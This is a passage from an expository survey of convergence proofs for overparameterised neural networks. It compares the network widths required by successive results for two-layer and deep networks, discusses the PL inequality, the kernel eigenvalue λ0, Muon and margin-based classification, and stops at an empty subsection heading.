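The width n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) reflects loose steps in the proof as well as the difficulty of the problem. Later papers kept the same setting, a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss and any inputs for which λ0 is positive, and tightened individual steps. (Under logistic loss the width depends on a margin instead.)

### Counting changed activations more tightly

Du and colleagues used Markov's inequality to bound the kernel's change by a multiple of n²R/δ when each neuron moves at most a distance R. But each kernel entry is an average over m independent neurons, so a large change is far less likely than this bound allows for. A sharper inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − n² exp(−mR/10), all n² entries change by at most 2R. The spectral norm of the change is then at most 2nR, so each neuron can move up to R = λ0/(8n) rather than a distance of order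 δλ0/n².

Song and Yang used this sharper count in 2019. The rest of the proof stays the same. Each neuron moves at most 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0), and this is below λ0/(8n) if

m > 256 n³ ‖y − u(0)‖²/λ0⁴.

The squared initial error is of order n, so the required width is of order n⁴/λ0⁴. Song and Yang obtain the quadratic width in their paper's title, n², only under extra conditions, for example that no two inputs have an inner product larger than order 1/√n.

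### Why a zero initial output allows a different scaling

Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) lowered the required width to order n²/λ0² in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*. They used coupled initialisation and dropped the factor 1/√m, so the network is f(x) = Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x).

Each neuron then has to move only a distance of order 1/m, instead of 1/√m, for the output to change by order 1. The bound on each neuron's movement under gradient descent becomes

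4√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(m λ0).

The initial output is zero, so ‖y − u(0)‖ is ‖y‖, which is of order √n. Requiring the movement to stay below a multiple of λ0/n gives m of order n²/λ0².

Dropping the factor 1/√m does not help if the neurons are initialised independently, because the initial output has size √m and the initial error has size √(nm), which cancels the gain. With coupled initialisation, the output starts at zero however it is scaled.

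The smaller width comes from lazier training. In a network of 10,000 neurons, each neuron moves by about 0.0001 instead of 0.01. A still larger output scale would reduce the movement further, but it would not lower the width this proof requires, because the kernel at random initialisation must also be close to H∞. That condition alone requires a width of order n²/λ0², up to a logarithmic factor.

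For the two inputs at 60 degrees, coupled initialisation lowered the requirement of the original proof to about 84 million neurons. With the tighter count and the new scaling, the movement condition needs fewer than 600. The largest requirement, about 55,000, now comes from the random start. The guaranteed training time is still of order (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε) steps for a training loss of ε, as in the earlier proofs.

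In *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021) keep activation patterns fixed during training. They train a surrogate network in which separate, untrained weights determine which neurons are active on each input, then convert it into a ReLU network with the same outputs on the training set. Their theorem is for deep networks, but they state that the method also gives a width of order n² for one hidden layer. The guarantee is for a different training procedure, so it does not improve the bounds for ordinary ReLU training.

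### The lower bound

A network with far fewer than n neurons cannot fit every data set of n points, whatever the loss or training method. Munteanu and colleagues place n points at equal distances around a circle, with alternating labels +1 and −1. Multiplying an input by a positive number does not change the sign of the network's output, so the points can be rescaled to lie on a diamond with its corners on the axes. Along each side of the diamond, the output is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. Each of the m neurons does so at two places, so there are at most 2m + 4 changes of slope, including the corners. Any three consecutive points with alternating labels require at least one change, so m must be at least of order n.

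With constants and δ dropped, the orders for 1,000 examples and λ0 = 0.1 are as follows:

| Result | Width | n = 1,000, λ0 = 0.1 | Step that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/λ0⁴ | 10²² | Original proof |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 10¹⁶ | Separate bound on each kernel entry |
| Munteanu and colleagues | n²/λ0² | 10⁸ | Zero initial output, larger output scale |
| Lower bound | n | 10³ | None (holds for any training method) |

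### What λ0 hides

The table treats λ0 as constant, but for a fixed input dimension, λ0 falls as n grows because the closest inputs get closer together. This adds further powers of n to the required width.

For random inputs in three dimensions, λ0 lies between 1/n² and 1/n up to logarithmic factors, so the width n²/λ0² is between n⁴ and n⁶. For 1,000 examples, that is 10¹² to 10¹⁸ neurons instead of 10⁸. Song and Yang's n⁴/λ0⁴ becomes n⁸ to n¹². These widths grow more slowly with n in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, n²/λ0² is between about n^2.4 and n^2.9.

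*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) reports that on real data the smallest eigenvalue is typically extremely small and shrinks further as the data set grows. When Marreddy and Liu trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the loss fell quickly, but the guarantee based on this eigenvalue stayed almost flat.

Their explanation is that similar inputs usually have similar labels. If two inputs are a small angle θ apart and their labels differ by at most order θ, the squared component of the labels along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is only of order θ². Training therefore has little error to remove along this eigenvector, where it is slowest. This does not reduce the width bounds above, because they hold for arbitrary labels and so require the kernel to stay well conditioned in every direction.

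### Smaller widths for random inputs

The hidden layer has md weights, so the tangent kernel's matrix on the training inputs has rank at most md. Its smallest eigenvalue can be positive only if md is at least n, which means at least n/d neurons. That many might be enough, and some results for random inputs come close to this width.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that gradient descent on the hidden weights fits any labels once √(md) ≥ Cn, where m is the width, d the input dimension, n the number of training examples and C a constant. This requires a width of order n²/d. They assume a smooth nonlinearity and inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, with n between d and a constant times d². For ReLU they need √(md) ≥ Cn²/d, or a width of order n⁴/d³. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, and constants dropped, the two widths are 10⁴ and 10⁶.

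In both cases, each step multiplies the error by 1 − cd/n, where c is a constant, so reaching a relative error of ε takes on the order of (n/d) log(1/ε) steps. In the experiments, gradient descent fitted the data as soon as the number of weights exceeded n by a constant factor, well below n².

Their guarantee has a failure probability of about 1/n, however wide the network is. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) removes this limitation, again for smooth nonlinearities. Its result covers training both layers and needs only about n^(3/2) weights, but it assumes that the output weights are bounded. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the requirement rises to n^(5/3) without this assumption. With 1,000 examples and 100 dimensions,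 these weight counts correspond to about 300 and 1,000 neurons.

Daniely (2020) introduced coupled initialisation and reached a width of order n/d, or 10 neurons in the same example, again ignoring constants. The inputs are uniform on the sphere, the labels are random signs, and stochastic gradient descent fits all but a small fraction ε of the labels. Montanari and Zhong (2022) proved exact fitting at a width of order n/d, up to logarithms, for the same input distribution. Their result needs a large output scale, which keeps the network close to its linearisation. For random inputs, the kernel approach can therefore nearly reach the limit set by the number of weights.

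### When log n neurons are enough

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) guarantees convergence with only 4 log(n/δ) neurons, where n is the number of training examples and δ is the failure probability. For 1,000 examples and a 1% failure probability, that is 47 neurons. The inputs must be almost orthogonal. For unit inputs and labels ±1, the matrix of inner products between different inputs must have spectral norm below 1/√n. For random inputs in d dimensions this norm is about 2√(n/d), so d must exceed roughly 4n². With 1,000 examples that is 4 million dimensions, which gives the 47 neurons almost 190 million weights in total.

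The proof does not keep the weights near their initial values. It uses gradient flow on both layers and needs only one suitable neuron per example, meaning a neuron that is active on the example and has an output weight with the same sign as the label. The argument has three steps:

1. At the random start, a neuron is suitable for a given example with probability 1/4. The probability that none of the m neurons is suitable for some example is at most n(3/4)^m, which is below δ once m ≥ 4 log(n/δ).
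2. If each output weight starts at least as large in absolute value as the norm of its neuron's hidden weights, it keeps its sign throughout training. Because the inputs interact so weakly, every example also keeps at least one suitable neuron.
3. As long as every example has an active neuron, the squared gradient is at least a positive multiple of the loss, so the loss falls exponentially.

The guaranteed rate is of order 1/n because Dana and colleagues average the loss over the n examples, which slows gradient flow by a factor of n. For the summed loss used so far, the rate would be of order 1. When the inputs are exactly orthogonal, the final rate for the averaged loss lies between 1/n and 1/√n, and they conjecture that it is of order 1/√n with high probability.

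A rough calculation explains the faster rate. To produce outputs of order 1 on n orthogonal inputs, a few neurons must grow until their output weights reach order n^(1/4). The rate is proportional to the squared output weight divided by n, so it is of order 1/√n. The speed-up therefore depends on weights growing well beyond their initial size, whereas kernel proofs require weights to stay close to their initial values.

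The theorem holds for any overall scale of the initial weights, but it needs a strong assumption about the inputs. If the inputs are highly correlated, the neurons can all turn towards a single direction early in training, and the network then fails to fit the data. Dana and colleagues' result covers about √d random examples in d dimensions, and it is an open question whether this number can be raised to order d.

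### Noise instead of small movements

Tsipory and colleagues proved a bound in October 2026 that also holds when the weights move far from their initial values. It applies to gradient flow with added Gaussian noise and a small penalty on large weights, and it assumes a smooth, bounded nonlinearity. The noise decreases as the parameter β increases.

The noise limits how far the probability distribution of the weights can drift from the initial one. Roughly, an event with probability p at initialisation has probability at most of order p^(1/β) at any later time. If the inputs are well separated, the kernel is badly conditioned at initialisation with probability about exp(−cm/n), up to logarithms in the exponent. During training, the bound on this probability becomes about exp(−cm/(βn)), which is small only if m is much larger than βn. The noise also leaves a training loss of order n/β, so β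 must be larger than n. Together, these conditions give a width of order n², up to logarithms.

This width is larger than the n^(5/3)/d for gradient descent without noise, but the proof does not confine the weights to a small region. In Tsipory and colleagues' experiments, noisy training turned the network's gradients well away from their initial directions. If the noise is switched off after a long enough time and d is much smaller than √n, the training loss goes to zero with probability approaching one.

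### A guarantee for Muon

All the results so far are for gradient descent or close variants of it. Muon is a newer optimiser that has worked well in training large language models. It keeps a running sum of gradients, called the momentum buffer, and at each step multiplies the buffer by μ and adds the current gradient. The buffer is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions. Muon scales the buffer to norm 1 and applies a fixed polynomial map to it five times, which brings the singular values closer together without changing the directions. It then updates the weights by the learning rate times the result.

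In *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization*, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) proved that Muon reaches any target training loss on the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues. The proof requires the update to point broadly in the same direction as the momentum buffer, with an inner product of at least κ times the buffer's norm. It also requires that none of the update's singular values exceed a constant M. Muon's five Newton–Schulz steps satisfy these conditions with κ = 2/3 and M = 5/4. Near initialisation the gradient changes slowly, so with a small enough learning rate the update also points broadly along the current gradient, and the loss falls.

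The required width is of order n⁵/(λ0⁴δ³). With output weights ±1 the explicit condition is

m ≥ 5·10¹² (M/κ)⁸ n⁴ (n + ‖y‖²)/(λ0⁴δ³).

The multiplier (M/κ)⁸ is about 153, so the leading constant is nearly 10¹⁵. The power of n is one lower than in the theorem for gradient descent because this proof counts the neuron–input pairs whose activation changes instead of summing changes over n² kernel entries.

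Muon's update does not shrink as the gradient shrinks, so a fixed learning rate cannot bring the loss to zero in this analysis. For a target loss ε, the learning rate must be proportional to (1 − μ)√ε, and the number of steps grows like 1/((1 − μ)√ε). Lowering the target by a factor of 100 therefore takes ten times as many steps, whereas for gradient descent the number of steps grows only logarithmically. The theorem shows no benefit from momentum.

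Roy and Chakraborty tested the mechanism on 20 random inputs in 100 dimensions, with labels from a fixed teacher network and λ0 = 0.335. They used six widths between 64 and 2,000, with five random starts for each. All 30 runs reached the target loss of 0.01, although the theorem requires about 2 × 10²⁷ neurons for this data set. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue never fell below 0.82 λ0, while the proof requires only λ0/2. The weights moved less than 0.2% of the distance the proof allows. The bound is clearly far larger than necessary here, but runs on a single small data set cannot show how the necessary width grows with n.

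Even without knowing λ0, one can estimate a lower limit on the width the theorem requires for a data set of realistic size, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If the images have unit length, every diagonal entry of H∞ is 1/2, so λ0 cannot exceed 1/2. Even if λ0 were 1/2, the theorem would require about 6 × 10⁴³ neurons for labels ±1 and a 5% failure probability. If two of the images were 0.01 radians apart, it would require at least 6 × 10⁵³. For λ0 = 1/2, the n²/λ0² bound for gradient descent gives 10¹⁰ neurons with constants dropped.

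In the random-label experiment, a network with 512 hidden neurons fitted 99.34% of the labels on the same images, though under somewhat different training conditions (ten classes and stochastic gradient descent). It has over a million weights, or more than 20 per image. This is far below n² but consistent with Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's observation that a constant multiple of n is enough in practice.

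## Proofs for deep networks

With one hidden layer, every hidden neuron receives the training inputs, which never change. In a network with L hidden layers, each layer after the first receives the outputs of other neurons, which change during training. A small change near the input can therefore grow on its way to the output. Proofs for deep networks have to bound this growth, and the width they require depends largely on how tight the bound is.

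### Following the loss instead of the predictions

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that gradient descent trains a deep ReLU network to fit any labels if every hidden layer has m neurons, where m is polynomial in n, L and 1/s, and s is the smallest distance between two inputs. Layer ℓ computes h_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)), and the entries of W_ℓ start as independent Gaussians with variance 2/m. The inputs have unit length and share the same last coordinate, which acts as a bias and ensures that no two distinct inputs are parallel. Training changes only the hidden matrices W_ℓ.

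The proof treats the loss as a function of the weights. Write F for the training loss, since L now stands for the depth, and W for all the trained weights together. For a network with one output, two facts hold with high probability at every W close enough to the random start. One is that the squared gradient is comparable to the loss:

gF ≤ ‖∇F‖² ≤ GF,

with g of order sm/n² and G of order Lnm. The left-hand inequality is gradient dominance. It rules out any point near the start where the gradient vanishes but the loss does not. The other fact is semi-smoothness. For a small change V of the weights,

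F(W + V) ≤ F(W) + ∇F(W)·V + a‖V‖√F(W) + b‖V‖²,

with b of order nL²m. For a smooth loss the term with a would be unnecessary. It accounts for the kink in ReLU, and the coefficient a depends on how many neurons have switched on or off since the start.

Together these facts give geometric decay in two lines. A gradient step has V = −η∇F, and inserting the bounds on the gradient gives

F(new) ≤ (1 − ηg + ηa√G + η²bG) F(old).

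If a is at most g/(4√G) and η is at most g/(4bG), each of the two positive terms is at most ηg/4. Every step then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηg/2. With the orders of magnitude above, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of (n⁶L³/s²) log(1/ε) steps.

Both facts hold only near the initial weights, so the proof must show, as the two-layer proof does, that the weights stay there during training. Each step moves the weights by η‖∇F‖, which is at most η√(GF). Because F decays geometrically, the steps add up to at most 4√(G F(0))/g, where F(0) is the initial loss. If F(0) is of order n, this bound is of order n³√L/(s√m). It shrinks as the network widens, but the size of the region in which gradient dominance holds does not depend on m, so the weights stay inside that region when m is large enough. A large enough m also makes the kink term small enough, because fewer neurons switch.

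This argument needs only two inequalities along the path of the weights and does not involve the kernel matrix, unlike the two-layer proof, which tracked the predictions. It is therefore easy to adapt to other losses and to stochastic gradient descent. For any smooth convex loss, Allen-Zhu and colleagues guarantee an error of ε after on the order of 1/ε steps. For the cross-entropy loss, they guarantee 100% training accuracy after a number of steps polynomial in n, L and 1/s.

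### Why the gradient stays large

At random initialisation, signals keep about the same length as they pass through the layers, because multiplying a unit vector by the weight matrix W_ℓ gives a vector of squared length about 2, and ReLU removes about half of that. Bounding each layer separately would still give a factor of about 2 per layer for the worst direction, or 2^L over L layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the product of the layers directly and get a factor of only √L. They also show that two inputs a distance s apart remain at least a constant times s apart in every layer, provided s is at most of order 1/L.

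The next step is to show that these properties survive training. If each hidden matrix has moved by at most ω in spectral norm, then at most of order mLω^(2/3) neurons per layer have switched on or off for a given input. A counting argument explains the exponent. The pre-activations in a layer have typical size 1/√m, so about m·ξ√m of them start within ξ of zero. Any other neuron switches only if its pre-activation shifts by more than ξ. If the layer's pre-activations shift by ω in Euclidean norm, at most ω²/ξ² neurons can do so. Setting the two counts equal gives ξ = ω^(2/3)/√m, which makes each count mω^(2/3).

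The remaining step is to show that the examples' contributions to the gradient do not cancel. Each contribution is the product of a hidden vector and an error signal passed back from the output. For a single example, both factors are large. For several examples, the separation between the hidden vectors gives each contribution enough independent randomness, so the sum stays large.

The same estimates show that training remains in the kernel regime. The tangent kernel changes by at most order L³ω^(1/3) relative to its diagonal entries, up to logarithms. Since ω is of order 1/√m, this bound shrinks only as m^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold requires a network a million times wider. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with standard image networks, Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that the gradient stayed large enough to lower the loss even after the weights had left the region the theorem covers.

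### Classification with a gap between the classes

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, used a similar argument for two-class problems, but required only inputs with different labels to be at least some distance φ apart. Inputs with the same label can be closer because a classification loss always falls as y_i f(x_i) grows, so their gradients push the output in the same direction. With the squared loss, one prediction may be too high and the other too low, so the gradients can oppose each other.

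This condition is much easier to satisfy on large data sets, because a gap between two classes can stay constant as n grows.

The theorem covers every smooth loss ℓ(z), with z = y_i f(x_i), that tends to zero and whose slope satisfies −ℓ′(z) ≥ min(α₀, α₁ℓ(z)^p) for positive constants α₀ and α₁ and some p ≤ 1. The required width does not depend on the target loss ε when p < 1/2, grows like log(1/ε) when p = 1/2, and grows like ε^(1−2p) when p > 1/2. The logistic loss has p = 1, because its slope is proportional to the loss when the loss is small. The squared gradient then shrinks like the squared loss, so gradient dominance fails near zero loss and the required width grows like 1/ε.

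### A kernel eigenvalue is a gradient-dominance constant

For the squared loss, tracking predictions and bounding gradients come to the same thing, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) show in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. Let u be the vector of predictions, y the labels and K(W) the matrix of the tangent kernel on the training inputs. By the chain rule,

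‖∇F‖² = (u − y)·K(W)(u − y) ≥ λmin(K(W)) ‖u − y‖² = 2λmin(K(W)) F.

If the smallest eigenvalue is at least μ throughout a region, the loss satisfies ‖∇F‖² ≥ 2μF there. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, the standard form of gradient dominance. Under gradient flow, it gives the same exponential decay as the two-layer proof. Conversely, where the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the inequality fails for some choice of labels, because the gradient vanishes while the loss is positive.

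A model with two weights, p and q, illustrates this. Let the output be pq and the label 1, so that F = ½(pq − 1)². The kernel is the single number p² + q², and the inequality holds with μ = p² + q², which is positive everywhere except at the origin, a saddle point with loss ½. The solutions form a hyperbola, but the minimisers of a convex function always form a convex set, so F is not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution. Liu and colleagues argue that this is typical, because with more weights than examples the solutions usually form a curved surface. The loss is then not convex even near a solution, but it can still satisfy the PL inequality almost everywhere.

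### How far the inequality must hold

The inequality is useful only if it holds everywhere the weights go. Let J bound the factor by which a change in the weights can change the prediction vector. Liu and colleagues prove that if the PL inequality holds in a ball around the start with radius

R = 2J‖u(0) − y‖/μ,

then the ball contains a solution, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to one geometrically. No solution can be closer than ‖u(0) − y‖/J, so the weights as a whole must move a distance that does not vanish with the width. For stochastic gradient descent the guaranteed radius also contains the factor n/δ, since an unlucky sequence of batches can take the weights further.

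In the two-weight model started at p = 5, q = 0, J is at most 5.6 and μ is at least 4.4² ≈ 19.4 within a distance of 0.6. The required radius is then 0.58, which is less than 0.6, so the condition holds. When the model starts at p = 1, q = 0, the condition fails for every radius. Gradient flow still reaches a solution from there because it keeps p² − q² fixed at 1, so the kernel never falls below 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a larger output scale at the start makes it easier to meet.

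Liu and colleagues check the condition in a wide network using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of an output with respect to the weights. If its norm is at most H in the ball, each output's gradient changes by at most HR, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue falls by at most 2J√n·HR. For a smooth two-layer network with output scaling 1/√m, the Hessian is block diagonal, with one block per neuron, a_r σ″(w_r·x) x xᵀ/√m. The Hessian's norm is that of its largest block, which is of order 1/√m, while the gradient has order 1 because all m neurons contribute to it. Inserting R, with J² of order n and an initial error of order √n, gives a width of order n⁴/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue at the start. This is the same order as in the machine-checked proof for smooth nonlinearities.

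In a deep network with smooth nonlinearities, the Hessian's norm is at most of order R^(3L)/√m, up to logarithms. This gives a width of order nR^(6L+2)/(λ − μ)², where R is of order 1/μ. For μ = 0.1, the factor (1/μ)^(6L+2) is 10²⁰ with three hidden layers and 10⁶² with ten. The formula understates the dependence on n because it treats J and the initial error as constants.

The PL inequality can also hold when the kernel changes a great deal, so convergence does not require a nearly constant kernel. For example, if a further nonlinear function with a slope of at least ρ > 0 is applied to the network's output, the Hessian is no longer small and the kernel can change, but the kernel's smallest eigenvalue remains at least ρ² times its original value. Liu and colleagues also cover networks that are slightly too small to fit the data. If the inequality holds wherever the loss exceeds ε, gradient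 descent still reaches a loss of ε at a geometric rate.

### What depth costs

*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the prediction-tracking proof to deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. For plain networks, the proof requires a width of order 2^(O(L)) n⁴/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel for the last hidden layer's weights. The required width grows exponentially with the depth L because the proof bounds the layers one at a time, and if each layer can double an error, 30 layers can multiply it by about a billion.

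One proof limits the growth of errors across layers by using a residual network, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it. The correction is scaled by 1/L, where L is the number of layers, so each layer multiplies an error by at most 1 + c/L for some constant c, and all L layers together multiply it by at most e^c. With c = 1 and 30 layers, the error grows by a factor of at most 2.7. For n training examples, the proof then requires a width of order n⁴L².

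Allen-Zhu and colleagues obtained a polynomial bound for plain ReLU networks, so the exponential bound does not prove that plain networks need exponential width. They disputed the claim that residual networks have an exponential advantage, and pointed out that Du, Lee and colleagues' proof shows that λ is positive but gives no lower bound on it, so 1/λ could be very large. Du, Lee and colleagues accept that careful initialisation may avoid the exponential for ReLU, but answer that n matters more than L in practice, since a network such as VGG has about 16 layers while ImageNet has about a million images.

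The polynomial bounds grow much faster with n. Noy and colleagues put the required width at n²⁴L¹² for Allen-Zhu and colleagues and n²⁶L³⁸ for Zou and colleagues. Difan Zou and Quanquan Gu later reduced it to n⁸L¹². Noy and colleagues calculate that even this width would require about 10¹⁷² parameters for a network with 1,001 layers trained on ImageNet.

### When depth is comparable to width

The width must grow with depth if the kernel is to be nearly fixed. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that for a plain ReLU network of depth L and width m at random initialisation, the mean of K(x, x)² divided by the square of the mean of K(x, x) is exp(5L/m), up to constant factors.

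The number 5 arises because, with a Gaussian pre-activation, the variance of a ReLU neuron's squared output is 5 times the square of its mean. Averaging over m neurons reduces this ratio to 5/m, so each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. The product of L such factors has a second moment of (1 + 5/m)^L, or about exp(5L/m). The exponential is 1.05 for 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and 148 for 100 layers of 100 neurons.

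If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel therefore stays random however large the network becomes. It also changes during training. On average, one gradient step on a single example changes K(x, x) by a relative amount of order (L²/(md)) exp(5L/m) per unit of learning rate, where d is the input dimension. Hanin and Nica suggest that very deep and wide networks could learn features even under the scaling that normally prevents it. But they note that gradient training of these networks is numerically unstable unless L/m is fairly small, so this could happen only in a narrow range of L/m.

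For a fixed depth, calculations of the leading correction suggest that the kernel changes far less during training than the proofs guarantee. In the survey by Golikov and colleagues, the change is of order 1/m for smooth nonlinearities, while the proved bounds are of order 1/√m from the Hessian and m^(−1/6) for deep ReLU networks. The derivation relies on a conjecture about averages over random weights that has been proved only in some cases.

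Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, compute such corrections systematically, with the diagrams physicists use to organise long expansions. Their first-order results match the statistics of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU networks, they prove that the diagonal of the kernel matrix needs no correction. This agrees with Hanin and Nica's exact formula for the mean of K(x, x), which does not depend on the width. Such an expansion is not a guarantee, because it does not bound the terms it omits.

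Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves explicit bounds, but only for the network's output at random initialisation. For independent weights that need not be Gaussian, the distance between the output's distribution and its Gaussian limit is at most of order 1/√m. Because the constants are explicit, the bound can be applied when depth L and width m grow together. It still tends to zero if L grows no faster than (log₂ m)^(1/3), which is 2.7 for a million neurons per layer. Celli obtains much better bounds in special cases, such as order L/m for a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and a single input, which suggests that the restriction on depth comes from the generality of the method.

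### One wide layer

All the training results so far require every hidden layer to be wide. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020) requires only the first hidden layer to have at least n neurons. The others can have fixed widths, as long as the widths do not increase from the second layer onward. Such a network has no fixed infinite-width kernel, so the proof uses gradient dominance directly.

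The proof uses only the gradient for the weights between the first and second hidden layers. This gradient is the product of the first layer's outputs on all n examples and the error signal passed back from the network's output. If the first layer has n neurons, its outputs can form a matrix of rank n, and multiplying by such a matrix cannot cancel a nonzero error signal. Because the later layers narrow towards the output, their weight matrices can pass an error signal back without losing any part of it. When both conditions hold, the squared norm of the gradient is at least a positive constant times the loss.

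The nonlinearity must be smooth, with a slope between a positive constant and 1, so that it never blocks the error signal completely. A smoothed ReLU with a small positive slope on the negative side qualifies, but ReLU itself does not. The data only have to give the first layer's output full rank, which almost every data set does when the nonlinearity is analytic.

Exactly n neurons are enough only for a special initialisation, with very small or zero weights into the second hidden layer and large weights after it. With the common LeCun initialisation, where a weight's variance is one over the number of inputs to its neuron, the first layer needs a width of order n²·2^(O(L))/λ*², where λ* is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Gram matrix of the first layer's outputs. Nguyen and Mondelli prove that λ* stays above a constant for a broad class of random inputs if n is at most a fixed power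 of the input dimension.

### About √n neurons per layer

A layer with fewer than n neurons cannot give n linearly independent output vectors, so the argument from the first layer's output requires a width of at least n. But two neighbouring layers of √n neurons have n weights between them, which could be enough to keep the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue above zero. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2023), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, proved that this many weights is enough, up to logarithmic factors. If the product of the last two hidden widths exceeds n log⁸ n by a growing factor, the smallest eigenvalue at initialisation is at least of the order of that product.

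The proof keeps only the part of the kernel that comes from the weights between these two layers. For each example, the gradient with respect to these weights has one entry per weight, each the product of an entry of the earlier layer's output and an entry of the backpropagated error signal. After subtracting averages over the data, the n gradient vectors are close to independent random vectors in a space of more than n dimensions, and such vectors are very unlikely to be nearly linearly dependent.

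The result requires inputs drawn independently from a distribution in which every function that varies slowly with the input stays close to its mean. Gaussian inputs, uniform inputs on a sphere or a cube, and images from a generative network all qualify. The nonlinearity must be smooth, which again excludes ReLU, and each layer may be at most a constant factor wider than the previous one. This ties the widths to the input dimension d, so the number of examples n must be well below d². CIFAR-10 easily satisfies that, with 50,000 images and d² of about 9.4 million. The logarithms are a bigger obstacle. For 50,000 examples, √n is 224, but √(n log⁸ n) is about 3 million.

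| Result | Nonlinearity | Wide layers | Required width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU | All | n²⁴L¹² |
| Zou and colleagues (classification) | ReLU | All | n²⁶L³⁸ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues, plain | Smooth | All | 2^(O(L)) n⁴/λ⁴ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues, residual | Smooth | All | n⁴L² |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, special start | Smooth, slope never near zero | First | n |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, LeCun start | Smooth, slope never near zero | First | 2^(O(L)) n² |
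| Bombari and colleagues | Smooth | None | √n, up to logarithms |

The table omits constants and most factors that depend on the data. Bombari and colleagues do not track how their constants may depend on the depth.

Bombari and colleagues also prove that training succeeds at the same width with a modified initialisation, which a positive eigenvalue at the start does not by itself imply. They use coupled initialisation in the last hidden layer and multiply the variance of the output weights by d³n². For data the size of CIFAR-10, the output weights then start about 8 billion times larger than usual, which forces lazy training. The loss falls geometrically, and if all the widths are comparable to d, the number of steps is of order n log(1/ε).

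In their experiment, they trained four-layer ReLU networks with the Adam optimiser on Gaussian inputs and random Gaussian targets, using neither the special initialisation nor a smooth nonlinearity. The final loss dropped from about 1 to 0 once the widths reached the order of √n, so the extreme output scale appears to be needed for the proof rather than for training.

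## Classification proofs that start from a margin

The convergence proofs for the squared loss need an invertible Gram matrix H∞ because they cover every possible set of labels. A classifier only needs the right sign on each example. With the logistic loss, a proof can start from one reference network, close to the random initialisation, that classifies every example correctly with a positive margin, and then show that gradient descent does about as well as this network.

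For the pair of inputs 0.01 radians apart, λ0 is tiny whatever the labels are, but the pair is hard to classify only if the labels differ.

### The margin assumption

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, turned this idea into a theorem for the two-layer ReLU network with output scaling 1/√m and fixed output weights ±1. They assume that some function v gives every possible initial weight vector z a direction v(z) of length at most 1, such that

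y_i E[v(z)·x_i 1{z·x_i > 0}] ≥ γ

for every training example, with z Gaussian and γ > 0. The vector v(z) is the direction in which a neuron that starts at z should move, reversed if its output weight is −1. The expectation is the effect of all these moves on the output of an infinitely wide network. The margin γ is the smallest such effect in the right direction, and it cannot exceed 1/2 because a neuron is active on a given input only half the time.

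For the pair 0.01 radians apart, a direct calculation gives a margin of almost 1/2 if the labels agree and about 0.004 if they differ. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the margins are 0.46 and 0.33 respectively. If a linear classifier separates the data with margin γ0, moving every neuron in that classifier's direction gives a margin of γ = γ0/2.

The margin assumption is weaker than assuming that the Gram matrix is invertible, since γ is always at least λ0/n. It therefore holds whenever no two inputs are parallel. But for arbitrary labels, Ji and Telgarsky guarantee only a margin of order s/n³, where s is the smallest distance from one input to another input or its negative.

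### Building the reference network

A finite network has only m neurons, so the proof evaluates v at their initial weights. Neuron r moves by U_r = a_r v(w_r)/√m, and all these moves together, written U, have length at most 1. Their first-order effect on y_i f(x_i) is

(1/m) Σ_r y_i v(w_r)·x_i 1{w_r·x_i > 0}.

This is an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, with mean at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average is at least γ − √(2 log(n/δ)/m) on all n examples at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A width of order log(n/δ)/γ² is therefore enough to preserve most of the margin. This width depends only logarithmically on the sample size because the proof requires n averages to be accurate, which is much easier than controlling the smallest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix.

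The reference network has weights W* = W(0) + ρU, with

ρ = (4/γ)(√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε)).

With high probability, the square-root term is large enough to offset the random initial outputs. The log(4/ε) term then brings the loss on every example below ε/4. The logistic loss falls exponentially as y_i f(x_i) grows, so making the target loss 1,000 times smaller adds only about 28/γ to the distance ρ.

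### Keeping the reference network good during training

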